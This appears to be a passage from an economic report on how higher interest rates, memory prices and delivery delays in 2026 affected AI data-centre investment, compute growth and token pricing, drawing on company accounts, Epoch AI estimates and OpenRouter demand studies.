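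OpenAI's delayed listing is poor evidence that higher interest rates slow AI progress. In June the company was considering postponing the listing to 2027 because technology shares were volatile, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited concern about AI safety instead, according to Berkowitz and Phifer's *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (2026).

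By December OpenAI was also having difficulty raising money privately. It had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but was now seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to 聯合新聞網's *傳OpenAI募資受阻 IPO延至明年上半年*, citing a Financial Times report. Its annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20 per cent below its internal target for the quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

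Anthropic faced the same interest rates and raised $81 billion in November in the largest public offering ever. Investors valued it at $1.5 trillion, less than the $2 trillion first expected, so market conditions may have lowered its valuation. But the two labs' different results in the same weeks suggest that OpenAI's problem was its weak sales and heavy losses. OpenAI still had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, enough to keep paying for compute for some time.

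### How CoreWeave kept building

CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue rose 168 per cent to $3.66 billion, but the company paid $846 million in interest and earned only $207 million before interest, according to results published on 10 November (CoreWeave, 2026). It expected to pay more than $1 billion in interest in the fourth quarter, yet it raised the lower end of its capex forecast for the year, according to RTTNews' *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026).

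CoreWeave changed how it would pay for its data centres. Its finance chief ruled out further unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current yields, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). Customers were due to pay about $9 billion in advance within three months. The chief executive, Michael Intrator, expected prepayments and support from hardware partners such as Nvidia to fund most of 2027's spending. He also said CoreWeave could sell all its capacity at once to waiting buyers.

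CoreWeave raised its prices by 25 per cent in July and by another 10 per cent later in the quarter, according to International Business Times Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). Both increases came before the October squeeze, so they reflect strong demand more than an attempt to pass on interest costs. A company that can raise prices by a total of 37.5 per cent within one quarter can survive expensive debt for longer than its interest bill alone would suggest.

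CoreWeave's shares rose about 20 per cent the day after the results, but by 20 November they were 48 per cent below their 13 October level. Yields on its unsecured bonds approached 18 per cent on 4 December, after news of OpenAI's weak revenue. OpenAI has agreed to pay CoreWeave around $22 billion over several years, so doubts about OpenAI's sales quickly led investors to doubt whether CoreWeave could repay its debt.

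That same week, however, CoreWeave borrowed $4.35 billion for six years at only about three percentage points above the benchmark rate. According to *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031: Rendite bis 18 Prozent*, the loan pays for Nvidia chips that CoreWeave will use to serve Meta. Investors had offered more than $10 billion. They were lending against the chips and Meta's contract, so the rest of CoreWeave's business mattered much less to them.

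### Neoclouds and hyperscalers

Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft reached a record in the same quarter that Treasury yields had their largest rise on record. Over the three months to early December, the premium investors demanded over safe benchmark rates rose by only 0.15 percentage points for these four companies, compared with 1.78 points for Oracle and 5.57 points for CoreWeave's unsecured bonds.

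*CoreWeave Anleihen* wrongly presents these numbers as the premiums themselves. If CoreWeave's bonds yielded 17.5 per cent with a premium of only 5.57 points, safe bonds would have to yield about 12 per cent. Another German market report, *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031: 9,75 Prozent Kupon*, treats Oracle's 1.78 points and the four companies' 0.15 as increases over three months, which fits the yields. It puts CoreWeave's full premium at 11.3 points on 1 December.

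The table's yields come from a single data provider. The table applies them to Epoch AI's $44 billion site and assumes that servers lose 20 per cent of their value a year, that everything else loses 5 per cent, and that the owner finances the whole site at the stated rate.

| Source of money, early December 2026 | Yearly rate | Yearly cost of the site |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon bond due 2031 | 5.5 per cent | $9.1 billion |
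| CoreWeave loan tied to Meta's contract | about 7 per cent | $9.8 billion |
| Oracle bond due 2035 | 8.7 per cent | $10.5 billion |
| CoreWeave unsecured bond due 2031 | 16.2 per cent | $13.8 billion |

With unsecured debt, CoreWeave would pay about 50 per cent more per year than Amazon for the same site. With a secured loan tied to Meta, it would pay about 7 per cent more. The real gap is between these figures, because shareholders also provide some of the money and want a higher return than lenders do. Such secured loans can cover more than 90 per cent of the related investment, so a neocloud with a strong customer can keep building. A neocloud whose customers are startups has no comparable option, and neither does a lab that is losing money.

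Oracle's position in the table shows that size alone doesn't protect a hyperscaler from tighter credit. Oracle has more debt relative to its cash flow than Amazon or Microsoft, and the cost of insuring that debt reached a record in October. A company is more sensitive to credit conditions the more it has to borrow, which puts Oracle between the neoclouds and the other hyperscalers.

Borrowing has become more expensive even for strong companies. An index of highly rated technology bonds yielded about 6 per cent in late October, 1.4 percentage points more than a year earlier, according to *Unternehmensanleihen* (2026). Yields on the best-rated data-centre bonds rose from below 5 per cent at the start of the year to nearly 7 per cent, and a Morgan Stanley strategist expected issuing new bonds to become much more difficult at yields of about 8 per cent. Paying 1.4 percentage points more in interest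 would raise the yearly cost of the $44 billion site by about 7 per cent. If the elasticity is 1 and compute triples each year, this would put a hyperscaler about three weeks behind schedule.

A retreat by neoclouds alone would also have little direct effect on total investment. CoreWeave's planned capex for 2026 is about 5 per cent of what the four largest spenders expect to invest. If CoreWeave halved its capex and no other company made up the difference, the combined total would fall by about 2.5 per cent, or little more than a week's growth. Gartner, a research firm, forecasts much greater damage, with more than 80 per cent of neoclouds losing their independence because of a gap between data-centre costs and AI revenue, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*

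If a neocloud went bankrupt, a buyer or creditor could keep renting out its chips, and Nvidia has promised to buy, until April 2032, any capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. The more lasting effect would be on who owns new compute. If neoclouds can't borrow, the next sites will belong to companies with cash or strong credit, or to neoclouds that build for such companies. Labs and startups would then have fewer independent suppliers, which could raise their rents even if total compute hardly changed.

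### Measured responses and tax allowances

The hyperscalers' record third quarter came too soon after the rise in rates to show how they responded to it. Brandsaas and colleagues studied American data-centre projects from 2003 to 2025 and found that developers take about 11 months on average to go from plan to construction, and another 9 months to finish. For projects worth more than $250 million, these times are 15 and 20 months. Companies can cancel server orders faster than buildings, but most of their construction spending in autumn 2026 followed from decisions made when credit was cheaper.

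The paper's forecasts, which start from plans in September 2025, illustrate the delay. If developers immediately cut their new plans to a quarter of the recent pace, investment would be only 11 per cent lower by the end of 2026 than if plans had continued as before, but 42 per cent lower by the end of 2027. If the squeeze of October 2026 discouraged new plans to a similar extent, most of the fall in investment would therefore come in 2028.

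An econometric estimate of how data-centre investment responds to interest rates would be more useful than either episode, but Brandsaas and colleagues don't provide one. Their model includes only how long projects take to start and finish and the share that developers abandon, with no interest rate or tax. They cite Selgrad and Siani, who found that new projects play an important part in how companies' planned investment responds to monetary policy, but that research is not specific to data centres.

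Higher interest rates could reduce building by leading developers to abandon more projects. Developers have historically abandoned about 33 per cent of planned data centres, with the yearly rate varying from about 20 to 45 per cent, compared with 46 per cent of commercial projects generally. Brandsaas and colleagues calculate that a rise in the abandonment rate from 33 to 45 per cent would reduce investment by about 18 per cent. They suggest that large projects may be more sensitive to economic conditions, although the companies behind them may find it easier to borrow. They don't estimate how much a given rise in interest rates would change the abandonment rate.

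Tax allowances affect the same calculation. The One Big Beautiful Bill, which became law in July 2025, lets American companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers from their taxable profits in the year they buy it. Slok counts the law among the forces that kept the economy growing despite higher rates. At the federal rate of 21 per cent, the deduction on a $1 million server saves $210,000 in tax. If the company had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, the same $210,000 would be worth only about $181,000 today, assuming a cost of capital of 8 per cent.

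Immediate deduction therefore lowers the yearly cost of owning the server by about 3.5 per cent, as much as a one-percentage-point fall in the cost of capital would. If the cost of capital is 10 per cent, the benefit rises to about 4 per cent, because delayed tax savings are then worth less. Both figures are upper limits, because the previous rules still allowed some immediate deduction in 2026, though none from 2027.

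The allowance offsets part of the rise in interest rates for hyperscalers, which have profits to deduct it from. CoreWeave is making losses and must wait for most of the benefit, so the tax law widens the hyperscalers' advantage over builders like it. Hyperscalers that kept buying servers at higher interest rates in the autumn of 2026 were also responding to a tax cut, so their spending doesn't show how much they would have bought without one.

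Rates could still rise. By 11 November traders were treating an increase at the Fed's December meeting as certain, according to TradingPedia's *CoreWeave Surges 14% on Strong Earnings and Guidance Hike* (2026). Like Capital Economics, JPMorgan thinks hyperscalers' yearly spending could reach $1 trillion or more by 2027, as UA.News' *CoreWeave shares fall 16%, bond yields near 15%* reports. Spending that much would require much more borrowing, so it would test how sensitive hyperscalers are to interest rates in a way that the years after 2022 did not.

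## Company accounts and project records on dearer memory and late deliveries

A trillion dollars of capital spending in 2027 would buy fewer servers than it would have at 2025 memory prices. Some company accounts show how much of the extra spending went on higher prices and how much equipment arrived late.

### Why memory became scarce

An accelerator can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies data. To generate each token of a language model's answer, it has to reread large parts of the model from memory. Manufacturers therefore place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor. HBM is a stack of memory chips joined by thousands of vertical connections, which carry far more data per second than the wiring of ordinary memory.

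HBM takes roughly four times as much silicon as ordinary memory for the same storage, partly because the vertical connections take up space and a fault in one layer can ruin a whole stack. If a memory maker converts 20 of its 100 production lines from ordinary memory to HBM, those 20 lines produce only as much storage as five did before. Total storage output falls by 15 per cent, even though all 100 lines are still running.

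Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all HBM and most of the ordinary working memory in computers. They can't expand quickly, because a new factory takes years to build and equip. Every PC and server needs memory, so a modest shortage can cause a large price rise. If the price elasticity of demand for ordinary memory were 0.25, for example, a 15 per cent fall in supply would nearly double its price.

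AI servers contain so much memory that their cost closely follows memory prices. Memory makes up about a quarter of the price of a Vera Rubin rack, so if memory prices rose another 50 per cent and nothing else changed, the rack would cost about an eighth more.

### How much of the extra spending was higher prices

In its April earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said it expected capital expenditure of roughly $190 billion in calendar year 2026, including about $25 billion because of higher component prices. The same purchases would have cost about $165 billion at the old prices, so the increase would add about 15 per cent.

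The percentage increase for computing equipment alone was probably higher. Microsoft was spending about two thirds of its capex on what it calls short-lived assets, mainly accelerators and ordinary processors, and the rest on assets such as buildings. If that split held all year and prices rose only for the short-lived assets, Microsoft was paying about $127 billion for equipment that would previously have cost $102 billion, or 25 per cent more. The rise since 2025 could be even larger if Microsoft measured the $25 billion against an earlier plan that already allowed for some increase.

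With a fixed budget, Microsoft would have had to buy 13 per cent less. Instead, it appears to have raised its budget by more than the surcharge. In January, Fitzgerald had estimated that the company would spend at least $140 billion in 2026. The April plan was up to $50 billion higher, and component prices explain only half of that increase. The comparison is rough because the $140 billion was Fitzgerald's estimate, not Microsoft's guidance.

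This doesn't show that Microsoft ignores the price of hardware, because demand was rising at the same time. Customers wanted more capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, than it could supply, and the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expected the shortage to last at least through 2026. Without the price rise, Microsoft might have spent the same $190 billion and bought more with it.

Microsoft's capital spending rose 29 per cent, from $31.9 billion in January–March to $41 billion in April–June, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, reported that it added one gigawatt of capacity in each quarter. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, had forecast that component prices would account for about $5 billion of the increase, more than half. Leases and equipment that Microsoft had not yet switched on may explain the rest. The gigawatt figures are rounded, and they measure electrical power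 rather than compute, of which newer chips provide more per gigawatt.

The other large buyers also raised their plans, and Meta gave component prices as the main reason for its spring increase. Fitzgerald's compilation of the companies' 2026 guidance covers only three dates, so it omits Microsoft's April figure.

| Capex planned for 2026, in billions of dollars | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
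| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Higher prices could account for the whole increase in the four companies' planned spending between January and July. The midpoint of their combined range rose from about $645 billion to $733 billion, or to $748 billion if Microsoft's leases are counted as they were in April. If all four companies faced prices 15 per cent higher than their January plans assumed, $748 billion would buy what $650 billion would have bought before, which is close to the January midpoint.

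This is an upper limit on the effect of prices. Memory was already getting more expensive in January, so the plans made then probably allowed for some of the rise. Amazon also spends about a third of its capex outside its cloud business, on assets that contain much less memory. Still, the calculation shows that the upward revisions of 2026 are poor evidence that companies decided to build more.

Spending grew too fast over the full year for higher prices to explain all of it. The four companies spent 84 per cent more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Removing a 15 per cent surcharge leaves growth of about 60 per cent in what they bought. Even a 25 per cent surcharge on everything, including buildings, would leave growth of 47 per cent.

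If compute would otherwise triple each year and the price elasticity is 1, a 15 per cent surcharge puts a company about six weeks behind schedule. Microsoft probably lost less time than that, because it raised its budget.

### Why rents rose more than costs

Accelerator rents rose faster in 2026 than higher component prices can explain. The H100's hourly rent rose by about half between January and August, according to Silicon Data, while Microsoft's figures imply that new equipment became roughly 25 per cent more expensive. Most of the H100s for rent were also built before memory became so expensive.

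For a company deciding whether to buy more servers, such a rent increase can outweigh the higher purchase price. If equipment costs 25 per cent more but earns 50 per cent more per hour, it pays for itself about 17 per cent sooner, ignoring running costs. This calculation may overstate the benefit, because rents for newer chips don't necessarily rise as fast as the H100's. Nebius raised its posted rate for the newer B200 by 19 per cent on 1 October, which would not cover a 25 per cent rise in cost. Rents could also fall before a newly ordered server is running.

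In Microsoft (2026), Hood mentioned rising spot prices in July as a sign that demand exceeded supply. An analyst had asked how Microsoft could avoid both sharp price increases and lower margins. She replied that component prices were affecting everyone about equally, that new contracts could reflect them, and that Microsoft was trying to use its machines more efficiently. Customers with older contracts may therefore not pay the higher prices until they renew.

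### Why Microsoft's guidance fell

Microsoft's guidance fell from $190 billion in April to $175 billion in July and $170 billion in October. Microsoft attributed the July change to accounting and the October change to late deliveries, so the decline may not be a delayed reaction to higher prices.

In July, Microsoft began to assume that its data centres and offices would last 25 years instead of 15. Under American accounting rules, a lease that covers most of a building's life, which many companies define as 75 per cent, usually counts as a finance lease and is treated much like a purchase. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60 per cent of a 25-year life, so it can now count as an operating lease, which is closer to ordinary rent. Microsoft's capex includes finance leases but not operating leases, so the change removed about $15 billion from its capex forecast, although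 it still planned to use the same buildings. CFO Dive (2026) likewise reported that the company's plans were largely intact.

The October change followed a quarter in which Microsoft spent $45.2 billion, after telling investors to expect more than $50 billion (Martin, 2026, *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*). Jonathan Neilson, the company's head of investor relations, said that some cloud capacity from other companies had arrived late and that Microsoft had not changed its overall spending plan (UDN, 2026, *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*).

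According to Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* (2026), the late capacity was to come from "GPU-as-a-Service" contracts, under which outside companies supply accelerators for Microsoft to use. Hood expected the capacity in the first half of 2027. Microsoft records the full value of a finance lease in the quarter when the lease begins, so a late delivery can lower its reported capex even without a cancellation.

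News reports differ on which year the $170 billion covers. UDN assigns it to the fiscal year ending in June 2027 and, elsewhere in the same article, to calendar 2027. The spending so far fits calendar 2026, the year given in the July transcript for the preceding figure of $175 billion. Microsoft had spent $118.1 billion by the end of September, according to 卜, and expected to spend more than $50 billion in the last quarter, for a total of about $170 billion. The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026) also gives $170 billion as the total for 2026.

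Weak demand is unlikely to explain the shortfall, though it would have given Microsoft a reason to blame its suppliers. Azure's revenue grew 48 per cent in the quarter, up from 43 per cent in the previous one, and Microsoft forecast growth of 49 to 50 per cent for the next.

Microsoft didn't have to keep buying at high prices either. Hood explained in July that processors make up most of its spending and have relatively short lead times, so the company could slow its orders if demand changed. It could also postpone buildings or leave them partly empty. She was talking about a fall in demand, but Microsoft could have cut back in the same ways when memory became expensive. Instead, short-lived assets rose to about 75 per cent of its capex in the third quarter, from about two thirds in the previous three quarters. Hood expected spending to accelerate in early 2027, partly because of higher memory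 and storage costs.

Investors may make it harder for companies to keep absorbing such costs. According to Fitzgerald, the four companies' combined free cash flow (the cash left after expenses and investments) fell by 70 per cent to $62 billion over the year to September, and in the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Meta's shares fell about 7 per cent the day after it raised the low end of its spending range, while Microsoft's rose after it reported lower capital spending than expected.

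Share prices also reflected other news, including Azure's strong growth and disappointing advertising sales at Alphabet. Alphabet still expects its capex to exceed $300 billion in 2027, according to UDN.

### Late deliveries, power and permits

Microsoft cut its 2026 guidance by $5 billion, a fifth of what it was paying in higher component prices. The late deliveries may still have reduced its compute more than the higher prices did, because Microsoft could pay those prices out of its profits but could not use accelerators that had not arrived.

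Delays were also hurting suppliers. Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with specialist AI cloud companies, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). IREN, a specialist AI cloud company, pushed its target of more than $4 billion in annualised revenue back into 2027. Its AI cloud revenue for the quarter was $200 million, or $800 million annualised.

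Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting, cites several counts of troubled projects. In one, RegLayer, a regulatory information company, found that at least 47 large American projects had been delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026. RegLayer calls the count conservative because it concentrated on the largest projects. However, the count gives a project that opens late the same weight as one that never opens, and it can't be turned into a failure rate without knowing how many large projects went ahead. RegLayer's business also depends on customers worrying about regulation, which is another reason for caution.

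Financial Times research found that more than 1,000 American communities had tried to introduce temporary bans or other restrictions on AI infrastructure in 2026. Because this figure counts attempts, it is a better measure of opposition than of lost capacity. A developer turned away by one town may also build in another after a delay of some months.

The brokerage Bernstein estimated in October that only about 35 per cent of the planned American pipeline was credible, which implies that about 65 per cent was not. Brandsaas and colleagues found that developers had historically abandoned about 33 per cent of planned data centres. The two figures may not cover the same kind of plan, though. A pipeline can include sites with no customer, power connection or money, and several proposals may compete for one customer. If so, most of them could fail without reducing the number of data centres that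 customers need. Bernstein's estimate also doesn't measure delays, since a credible project can still open late.

Some planned capacity depends on money that developers have yet to raise:

- SB Energy has not completed a single data centre and needs $174 billion to meet its commitments.
- Nebius said that its planned 5 gigawatts would require about $250 billion, of which it had raised around a fifth.
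- Nscale, a British neocloud, had 25,000 advanced AI chips running in August and plans to have nearly 500,000.

It would be wrong to attribute all the missing capacity to power and permits, since the credit squeeze affected the same companies.

Physical obstacles and costs also affect each other. Data-centre executives say some utility regulators have refused grid connections unless a project supplies its own power. A developer can then wait, or start sooner by paying for its own generators, which raises construction costs.

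Delays can make financing harder too, because many customers can cancel if a site isn't ready on time. Anthropic, for example, can leave a $45 billion agreement with Nscale if Nscale misses its financing or delivery deadlines. Lenders have to allow for the risk of cancellation, and if they lend less as a result, the project falls further behind.

Customers cause some of the delays. TeraWulf and Cipher, two former cryptocurrency miners, renegotiated leases and slightly extended delivery schedules for sites meant to serve Anthropic, partly because Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack had adjusted the designs. At one Texas site, Cipher got more time but agreed to pay the first $359 million of cost overruns, so the higher construction cost fell, at least initially, on Cipher and its investors rather than on Anthropic.

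Experienced builders have recovered some time. Microsoft says that over its last fiscal year it nearly halved the time between receiving new accelerators and putting them into service in its largest regions. Its Wisconsin data centre opened in April, six weeks ahead of schedule. Such gains help most when the chips have arrived and the building has power, so they do little for a site still waiting for a permit.

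### Epoch AI on lead times

Epoch AI argues that compute growth will slow even if money remains available, because larger expansions take longer. The argument runs as follows:

1. Investors don't know how much revenue a much larger amount of compute would earn. They therefore expand in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns before committing to the next stage.
2. They can judge the returns only after the new hardware is running and the lab has released products that use it.
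3. Each larger stage requires things that take longer to obtain. A lab can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a far larger order requires new power plants or chip factories.
4. Investors therefore wait longer between decisions, and compute grows more slowly.

Epoch AI estimated the lead times below, which run from planning a project to using its results. The amounts are what one lab has invested in compute.

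| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented accelerators | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own accelerators | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

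From these estimates, Epoch AI concludes that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expects the longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

The five-year delay depends heavily on how the lead times add up. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would produce a delay of under two years. Epoch AI gets a longer delay because it assumes that delays accumulate as compute grows. The delay could also be shorter because Epoch AI says a tenfold increase might add only four months instead of eight, although its main estimate is a year.

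If Epoch AI is right about 2035, the value of OpenAI's compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year on average instead of 2.2-fold. If compute prices also fall by 30 per cent a year, so that a dollar buys about 43 per cent more compute each year, total compute would grow about 2.2-fold a year instead of 3.1-fold. Under Whitfill and colleagues' proportional rule, AI progress would then be about a third slower. This effect would be far larger than the six weeks lost to a single 15 per cent price rise, because it would continue year after year.

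A lab can postpone the effect of more expensive hardware on its largest models. Epoch AI thinks frontier labs could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of their compute, which would leave less for experiments and inference. The slowdown might first appear as fewer new algorithms or tighter usage limits, while released models keep improving.

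Epoch AI acknowledges that lead times can be shortened. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with a typical one to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and they can open large sites one building at a time. Better benchmarks could help investors predict a model's economic value before its release. Epoch AI doubts that these measures will prevent a slowdown, but says there is little evidence on how much extra spending can shorten lead times.

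The least certain step in this argument is the assumption that investors wait to see what their machines earn before buying more. By the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed itself to $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not begun. The purchases are more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026, although they also include energy and inventory. Alphabet was therefore securing supplies years ahead, before it could know what the machines it bought in 2026 would earn. If other companies do the same, they can order the items that take longest to arrive early, and longer lead times will delay them less.

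Oracle's plan is closer to what Epoch AI expects. The company reportedly intends to add 7 gigawatts and reach more than 10 by the end of its 2028 fiscal year. It expects its capital spending to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and fall in 2029, when it wants to pay for growth without outside money.

Spending data up to late 2026 show no general slowdown of the kind Epoch AI predicted. Excluding a 15 per cent surcharge, the four largest spenders' quarterly purchases still grew by about 60 per cent over the year to September 2026. The argument could still be right, because much of the equipment that arrived in 2026 was for projects that began when the required investments were smaller, and the stages that depend on new chip factories are still to come.

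### Who is squeezed out first

Makers of consumer devices compete with data centres for memory. In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft's revenue from Windows licences on new PCs and its own devices fell 22 per cent from a year earlier, and its Xbox hardware revenue fell 14 per cent. The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Remains the Adult in the AI Room* links both declines to consumers' dissatisfaction with prices raised by the AI-driven memory shortage.

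The memory shortage explains only part of the expected decline in Windows revenue. Microsoft forecast that revenue from Windows licences on new PCs would fall by a high-teens percentage in April–June. It attributed about 6 percentage points of the fall to higher PC prices caused by memory costs, another 6 to comparison with an unusually strong previous year, when people were replacing PCs before support for Windows 10 ended, and the last 6 to PC makers running down their stocks.

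Licence revenue ended up falling only 5 per cent that quarter, because PC makers kept building up stocks as component prices rose. At first, buyers ordered more because they expected a shortage, which probably made the shortage worse. Microsoft expected revenue from Windows licences and its own devices to fall by a high-teens percentage over the fiscal year to June 2027.

Customers with fixed budgets get less compute when prices rise. If servers become 25 per cent more expensive, a university with a fixed grant can buy 20 per cent fewer. If the posted rate for H100s rises by 50 per cent, a startup that rents them at that rate gets a third fewer hours for the same money. Neither can draw on tens of billions of dollars in yearly profit, as Microsoft did. A large lab with a long fixed-price contract might pay no more until the contract ends. The overall loss of compute depends on how many buyers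 have fixed budgets, discounts or older contracts.

Companies that buy their own servers are also in a weaker position than large cloud providers. Hood argued that rising prices are harder on them than on cloud customers. She had a commercial interest in saying so, since Microsoft wants these companies to move to Azure. If they move, they join the customers already waiting for capacity there.

Microsoft seems to have protected its own research from the capacity shortage. Hood said in April that Microsoft was dividing new capacity between Azure customers, its own applications, research and development, and the replacement of old servers. She described all the uses other than Azure as high-return priorities, so external customers had to bear part of the shortage. In the following quarter, research compute, staff and data drove a 10 per cent rise in operating expenses, while total headcount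 was 2 per cent lower than a year earlier.

Companies may be funding some of their compute by cutting staff. In October Microsoft offered buyouts to about 60,000 workers, roughly a quarter of its workforce, although it expected only a small proportion to accept. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off* (2026) describes the offer as an attempt to offset AI spending, which has squeezed other budgets in recent years. A company that cuts staff to buy accelerators can keep its compute growing when prices rise, so its research may suffer less than the rest of the business.

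A frontier lab without Microsoft's profits is less able to protect all its work from cuts. OpenAI's decision to scale back Sora suggests that labs cut less important products before core services. They might cut research next, since the harm from doing so is harder to see.

More efficient software can make up for much of the lost hardware. Microsoft says it quadrupled the amount of work its accelerators handle for Copilot, its AI assistant, between January and July 2026. It also says one of its own image models reduced accelerator costs in PowerPoint by up to 84 per cent. Microsoft made these claims to investors about selected products, and they don't apply to the whole fleet. But if a task needs only a quarter of the accelerator time, its hardware cost falls by about 69 per cent even when the hardware is 25 per cent more expensive. Hood said Microsoft quickly sold the freed capacity on Azure,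 so the improvements gave waiting customers more compute but did not reduce the company's need for new servers.

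## Usage data and surveys on whether price holds back adoption

Most AI users never buy a server, so higher hardware prices can slow adoption only if they make finished tasks more expensive. How much of the increase reaches users depends on how AI providers set their prices and how many tokens each task needs.

### From hardware costs to users' bills

Suppose an accelerator costs its operator $3 an hour and processes 3 million tokens in that time. A million tokens then cost $1 to produce. The operator charges $2.50 per million, so a task that needs 100,000 tokens costs the customer 25 cents.

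Suppose an operator spends $1 to produce a million tokens and sells them for $2.50, and hardware then becomes 20 per cent more expensive. If capital costs make up 87 per cent of the cost of inference, the share given in *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads*, a million tokens now cost $1.17 to produce. The operator could keep its price at $2.50, which would cut its gross margin from 60 to 53 per cent. It could add the extra 17 cents to the price, a rise of 7 per cent. Or it could keep its margin at 60 per cent by charging $2.94, a rise of 17 per cent. If better software also let each accelerator process 20 per cent more tokens, the cost would fall back below $1 and the operator would not need to raise its price.

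In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) examined how often prices change on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models. Weighted by use, the prices of open models, which any company can download and host, changed in 10.5 per cent of weeks, compared with 0.9 per cent for closed models, which only the developer and its partners can run. At those rates, an open model's price changes about every ten weeks and a closed model's about every two years.

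Labs usually keep a closed model's launch price for as long as they sell it, and often charge about the same for its successor. So when hardware becomes more expensive, a lab will probably accept a lower margin at first. But the data end in December 2025, before most of the 2026 rise in server costs, so they don't show how labs respond to a large increase.

Token prices in 2026 didn't follow hardware costs closely either. Fortune reported a fall in effective token prices at OpenAI and Anthropic, which came after months of rising accelerator rents. However, labs with long contracts may not pay those higher rents until later.

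The effective price is what customers actually pay per token. It can fall while list prices stay the same, partly because of caching, which lets a provider reuse its earlier processing when a customer sends the same text again and charge much less for it. For example, if a programming tool sends a model 100,000 tokens of code at $1 per million and receives 5,000 tokens at $3 per million, the request costs 11.5 cents. If 80,000 of the tokens sent come from the cache at a tenth of the normal price, the request costs 4.3 cents. Even if every price then rose by 20 per cent, it would cost 5.2 cents, less than half the original amount.

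The price of a given level of capability has also fallen quickly. Demirer and colleagues find that the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about a thousand over two years. At that rate, falling prices would offset a 20 per cent price rise in less than three weeks. At the slower rate that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for graduate-level science questions, this would take about six weeks. But the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token stayed roughly constant in 2025, because they moved to better models as old ones became cheaper.

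### How demand responds to price on OpenRouter

Demirer and colleagues estimated the price elasticity of demand using open models, because several companies often host the same one at different prices. Each of their 32,539 observations covers one host, one model and one day. The estimates account for each host's speed and how much text it accepts in a request.

| What the estimate compares | Price elasticity | Standard error |
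|---|---|---|
| Different models and hosts on the same day | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Hosts of the same model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| Price changes by hosts of the same model, on the same days | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The estimate of 0.55 is too low because better models tend to cost more and also attract more use, which hides part of the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues consider the estimate of 1.11 the most credible. It implies that a host loses about 18 per cent of its tokens if it raises its price by 20 per cent and its competitors don't raise theirs. With the usual margin of error, the loss could be between 12 and 25 per cent. They call the estimates preliminary because hosts may change their prices for reasons that also affect demand.

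Demand for AI as a whole should respond less to price than demand for a single host, because a customer who leaves one host can get the same model from another. Suppose, as an invented example, that a host handles 100 requests a day and loses 18 of them after raising its price by 20 per cent. Of those, 14 go to other hosts and 4 are never sent. If every host had raised its price by 20 per cent, the 14 requests would have stayed where they were, and total use would have fallen by only about 4 per cent, an elasticity of about 0.2. Demirer and colleagues don't measure how many lost requests actually go to other hosts.

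OpenRouter's software can also choose a host by price for the customer. Some of the measured response may therefore come from the software redirecting requests, without any customer deciding to use less AI. Even so, an elasticity of 1.11 is low for companies selling an identical model. Many customers seem to care more about reliability or speed than price, or to check prices rarely.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that falling prices are unlikely to increase total spending on AI in the short run. By the same reasoning, if prices rose across the whole market, use would fall by a smaller percentage than prices rose, and customers would spend more in total. The effect on use could be larger over several years, because developers may never build some products if AI stays expensive, and data on day-to-day price changes can't capture that loss.

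Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed over 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter's records and found demand far less sensitive to price. Models that cost 10 per cent less had 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07, compared with Demirer and colleagues' 0.55. Both estimates, however, come from comparing different models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 13 times as much per token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and had about 50 per cent more use. Many customers will pay more for a model they prefer, but these comparisons don't show what they would do if its price rose.

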